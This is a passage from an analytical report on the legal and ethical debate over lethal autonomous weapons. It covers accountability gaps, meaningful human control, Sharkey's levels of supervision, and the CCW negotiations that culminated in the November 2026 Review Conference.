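- **The state.** It can owe compensation, but this is not criminal responsibility, and states have seldom paid for violations of IHL. Heyns still thought state responsibility could be important, because states choose the weapons and must review them.

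He feared that if everyone shared the responsibility, no one would bear it, and that judges would sympathise with whoever had pressed the button. He regarded accountability as part of the right to life. If using the weapons necessarily left nobody accountable, that would be a further reason to treat them as illegal.

Heyns did see one advantage in the machines. They would record every move, so investigators might learn more about their attacks than about a soldier's. His 2013 report had suggested making such recordings compulsory, reviewing them after every killing, and naming the responsible person in advance. The recordings would not, however, show whether anyone was at fault.

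Sassòli drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact, that people make and use the weapons. He thought that because IHL addresses only human beings, they remain responsible, and lawyers have to clarify what that responsibility includes. He would apply IHL to anything a state does in peacetime that is meant to have effects in war. As soon as a conflict started, a state that had programmed a weapon to ignore the law would then be in breach of its duty to take precautions. He called individual criminal responsibility "trickier".

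His approach works well when the harm is intended. Heyns agreed that anyone who programs a machine to cause a disaster can be held accountable. It also covers many defects that someone knew about. Heller imagined a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer had seen the fault in tests, but the officer who activated the weapon did not know about it. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, though that charge normally requires that someone else committed a crime, and the officer did not. An officer who kept using a weapon after it had malfunctioned could hardly plead ignorance.

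The hard cases that remain are those in which everyone acts in good faith and within the rules, but the machine does something nobody foresaw. Heller admits that no one would then be criminally responsible, but replies that the same is true of soldiers. A soldier commits no war crime if he fires by reflex when children creep up behind him and jab toy guns into his back, or if he attacks an ambulance that he honestly believes is a tank. For Heller, the important question is whether machines would cause such deaths more often than soldiers do.

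This is a good answer about criminal guilt, but a soldier's mistake differs from a machine's in other ways. A court can question the soldier about what he believed, and his commanders can discipline or retrain him even if he is acquitted. A software fault may be present in every copy of the weapon. An army that deploys a machine knowing it will sometimes behave unpredictably has taken that risk deliberately. Asaro argued that designing a system with no responsible agent is unethical, so he would blame people for the gap in responsibility even where he could not blame them for the particular death.

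Sassòli's condition that people can always predict what the weapon will do would rule out the hard cases, but it is demanding. Heyns thought surprises come from complex surroundings as well as from the machine, so testing can reduce them but not eliminate them. Very few weapons will satisfy the condition outside simple settings if Sassòli means it strictly. If he would tolerate occasional surprises, some deaths will still be no individual's fault.

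### The same objections as human rights claims

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic restated both objections in April 2025, in *A Hazard to Human Rights*. Their 2012 report had dealt mainly with the laws of war, while the new one applied human rights law to the use of autonomous weapons in both war and policing. It listed six rights and principles that the weapons would endanger, including dignity and the right to a remedy. On dignity, the two organisations repeated the familiar claim that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and reduces people to data. They presented the accountability gap as a wrong to the victims, who would have no remedy. They argued that it would be unfair to hold operators responsible for acts they could not foresee, and difficult to hold programmers or manufacturers liable.

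The dignity argument is stronger in policing than in war. Human rights law generally lets police kill only as a last resort to save life, so an officer must already judge a particular person at a particular moment. Heller's comparison with artillery does not work there. Part of his reply on accountability also does not answer the appeal to a remedy, because a victim's family can be owed an investigation and compensation even when nobody had a guilty mind. But this version of the objection does not necessarily lead to a ban. States could meet much of it by agreeing to investigate every unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon and pay compensation, whoever was at fault.

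## How much human control is enough, and did states choose a ban?

In April 2013 the campaign group Article 36 published a paper on British policy that gave opponents of autonomous weapon systems their best-known phrase. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and Article 36 asked what the promise meant. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer displays a target controls the weapon in a sense, but may know nothing about who is about to die. The group wanted international law to require "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. In a memorandum to diplomats that November, it explained what this would take:

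- The people who plan and carry out the attack know enough about the target, its surroundings and what the weapon will do there.
- A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Those people are accountable for the result.

The phrase caught on partly because people could support it for different reasons. Sharkey could support it on technical grounds, Asaro on principle, and a government without giving a reason. It also recast a prohibition as a duty, which is easier for diplomats to accept. In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that the two are equivalent, since a duty to control every attack forbids any weapon that nobody can control. That is true, but which weapons the duty forbids depends on how much control it requires.

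Heyns, who had asked for a moratorium in 2013, called in 2014 for a duty on all states to ensure meaningful human control over each attack. How much autonomy this duty allows depends on what counts as one attack. If an officer releases fifty drones against a column of tanks, and each drone picks its own tank, the officer may have launched one attack or fifty. The duty allows a good deal of autonomy if this is one attack, but comes close to the ban that Asaro wanted if it is fifty. Heyns wrote in 2017 that deliberation need not precede every release of force, so he probably meant "attack" in the broader sense.

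### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey gave a more exact answer. He told the ICRC's experts in 2014 that it was better to ask how far a person supervises a weapon than how autonomous the weapon is, and he distinguished five levels of supervision:

1. **A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.** This was Sharkey's ideal, as long as the person understands the situation at that moment, has time to think, and can call the attack off.
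2. **A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.** He could accept this if the person really deliberates and is free to reject every suggestion.
3. **A program chooses the target and a person must approve it.** He warned that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.
4. **A program chooses the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.** He found this unacceptable.
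5. **A program chooses the target and attacks alone.** He found this unacceptable too.

Only the last two levels describe autonomous weapons, so Sharkey's worry about automation bias also applies to weapons that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. The same worry weakens Asaro's suggestion that armies use an accurate machine to advise soldiers, since a soldier might approve whatever the machine recommends.

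Sharkey's main objection to the short veto was that the weapon fires if the person does nothing. Under IHL, soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must presume that he is. A soldier who is still in doubt when the time runs out has, in effect, allowed the attack. Sharkey later cited the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The case supports his point about time pressure, but it also counts against the exception he was willing to make for closely supervised missile defences such as the Patriot.

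### Does a short veto make a difference?

Lawyers and engineers often say that a person is "in the loop" if he must give the command to fire, "on the loop" if he can only stop the weapon, and "out of the loop" if he can do neither. Sassòli wrote in his 2014 article that these terms are relative and not very helpful. Someone has always programmed the weapon and sent it out, so every weapon has a person in some loop. He cared about whether the people who planned the attack had met their legal duties.

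Suppose an army guards a base with a gun that picks out approaching people and gives a soldier eight seconds to stop it from firing. Sharkey would forbid the gun. Human Rights Watch's 2012 proposal would also ban it, because eight seconds is too little time for real supervision. On Sassòli's approach, the army would have to show that the gun can recognise farmers and people who are surrendering. If it cannot, the gun is unlawful even with a soldier able to stop it. If it can, the army may use it, probably even without the soldier.

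Neither side thinks a veto counts for much if nobody has time to use it properly. They disagree about a gun that works, and they would also respond differently if the army extended the time for a veto to two minutes and gave the soldier a good camera. Sassòli held that the precautions an army must take depend on what its people can do, so the soldier would now have to look at each target. Sharkey would still object that the gun fires unless somebody stops it.

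An army can apply Sharkey's rule without knowing how often the gun is right, which may be very hard to find out. But outsiders would struggle to enforce the rule, because the difference between a gun that waits for approval and one that waits eight seconds may be a single software setting, which the army could change overnight.

### From a ban to two tiers

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in May 2014. Five of the 87 countries that attended backed a pre-emptive ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. States held two more informal meetings, in 2015 and 2016, before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By August 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries that supported a ban, including China, which wanted to forbid the use of the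 weapons but not their development.

Meanwhile, many states and campaigners were moving to a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The campaign proposed a treaty of this kind in 2019, built around a general duty to keep meaningful human control. In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. It would allow the others under limits on their targets, on the area and time in which they operate, and on their use near civilians, with a human able to step in. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty by 2026 with both prohibitions and regulations.

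This was only partly a retreat for the campaign. The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012 left out missile defences. The ICRC's broader definition includes them, so a treaty that uses it needs a second tier to keep them legal. But that tier would also include some weapons that Human Rights Watch had wanted to ban, such as a drone that hunts for warships by itself.

The General Assembly endorsed further talks on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, cites 161 supporters, a figure from a committee vote a month earlier. The resolution mentions the two-tier approach, but it only arranged informal consultations in New York for 2025, so voting for it did not commit a state to a treaty. Formal work stayed within the CCW, where a single state can block a decision.

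In November 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the experts a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A Dutch diplomat, in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, described this formula as carefully crafted. It allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that didn't to work on the same text. By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons, with the usual condition that nothing was agreed until everything was. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

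The drafters also looked for another name for human control. The chair's paper in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the new phrase looks like a compromise between American policy and the campaign's demand. It is also looser, since a commander could argue that very little control is appropriate in an empty stretch of sea. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a meeting in January 2026 at which one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow either kind of control. That delegation seems to have treated the two phrases as interchangeable.

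Varella reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the experts' March 2026 session. Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted in August that 66 of these states were parties to the CCW, and urged states to use the coming Review Conference to open negotiations on a new protocol to it. The experts' chair later told a United Nations meeting that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The ICRC (2026) had said the draft reflected real areas of agreement but still lacked several critical elements.

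### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from Monday 16 November until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that they start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

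Not all of those 98 states wanted a total ban. The campaign counted support for a binding instrument, which could prohibit every autonomous weapon, only a few, or none. Most of the drafting in the CCW had assumed that some autonomous weapons would remain legal. Press reports sometimes blurred the difference between an instrument and a ban. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) shared with his law students a press report that nearly 100 countries favoured a "legally binding ban".

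The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report that The News International published as *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure later forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, Imogen Foulkes reported in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

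In the end the parties agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, said Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Thöni explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

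The new word matters less than the lack of a commitment to binding rules. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. But the CCW's experts already had instructions from 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the GGE on LAWS (2022) recorded, and they produced no instrument. In 2026 states went further and agreed to draft an instrument rather than only its elements. The result could still be a protocol that binds those who join it, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and any party can block all three.

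States therefore chose neither a ban in November 2026 nor the moratorium that Heyns had asked for in 2013. Nothing they agreed to obliges anyone to stop testing, buying or using the weapons during the two years of talks. NPR concluded that the weapons would remain unregulated in the meantime. Sassòli would dispute that, because IHL applies to them as to any other weapon, but no state has accepted new limits.

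Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The campaign called the agreed mandate "watered-down", and a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse".

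Some observers and former military officers now think states should consider negotiating outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after the CCW's rules on mines disappointed them, and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be much stricter than anything the CCW will produce, but it would probably not bind the countries that resisted in Geneva, at least at first.

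### What the opponents of the weapons ask for now

Human Rights Watch still wants a treaty, and repeated the demand in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), days before the conference. But it no longer asks for a ban on everything it called a fully autonomous weapon in 2012. In recent years it has proposed a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and require human control over all others. Verity Coyle, deputy director of its arms division, called the November outcome "disappointing".

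Asaro and Noel Sharkey have pursued the same cause through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. In guidelines he wrote for the committee in 2018, Sharkey used his levels of supervision to show diplomats what a duty of human control should require. The coalition now calls for new law to ensure human control over force, though its website still uses a simpler slogan, asking visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots".

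### What each side would gain and give up

A two-tier treaty could favour Sassòli or his opponents, depending on what states put in the prohibited tier. A narrow version would prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with IHL. A wide version, which the ICRC and Human Rights Watch favour, would also prohibit weapons that target people, however accurate the weapons are. The table compares both versions with the ban Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012 and with Sassòli's 2014 reading of existing law.

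| Autonomous weapon | 2012 ban | Sassòli, 2014 | Narrow two-tier treaty | Wide two-tier treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise civilians, meant for use in towns | Banned | Already unlawful | Banned | Banned |
| Attacks enemy soldiers predictably and as lawfully as a human would | Banned | Allowed | Restricted | Banned |
| Hunts warships far from shipping routes | Banned | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
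| Shoots down incoming missiles | Left out | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |

The wide version would give Human Rights Watch most of what it wanted in 2012, along with limits on missile defences, which its first proposal did not address. But the group would have to accept autonomous attacks on ships, radars and other objects, and give up the simplicity of a rule against developing the weapons at all. Armies could keep developing machines that find and attack vehicles, and much of that technology would also help a machine find people.

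Asaro would have to give up more. Warships have crews, so a machine that is allowed to sink warships is allowed to kill people without anyone having considered their deaths at the time. A treaty that prohibits targeting people but permits targeting ships would protect his principle only for people outside military objectives. He could accept such a treaty as a compromise, but it would hardly establish the rule that a human must make each decision to kill.

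Judging by what he wrote in 2014, Sassòli would give up almost nothing under the narrow version. It would ban weapons he already considered unlawful, and its restrictions on the rest could settle questions he wanted states to answer, such as which precautions are feasible when a machine carries out the attack. Under the wide version he would have to give up his central hope, because it would forbid a machine that targets soldiers even if it spared civilians better than human soldiers do. It would even rule out the cautious use he recommended for the time being, against declared hostile forces in high-intensity wars. He may have changed his mind since 2014.

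Thöni expects the talks to work out which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states should only regulate. If the drafters see their task the same way, they are starting closer to the narrow version, and the 98 states that want a binding instrument will have to argue for anything wider.
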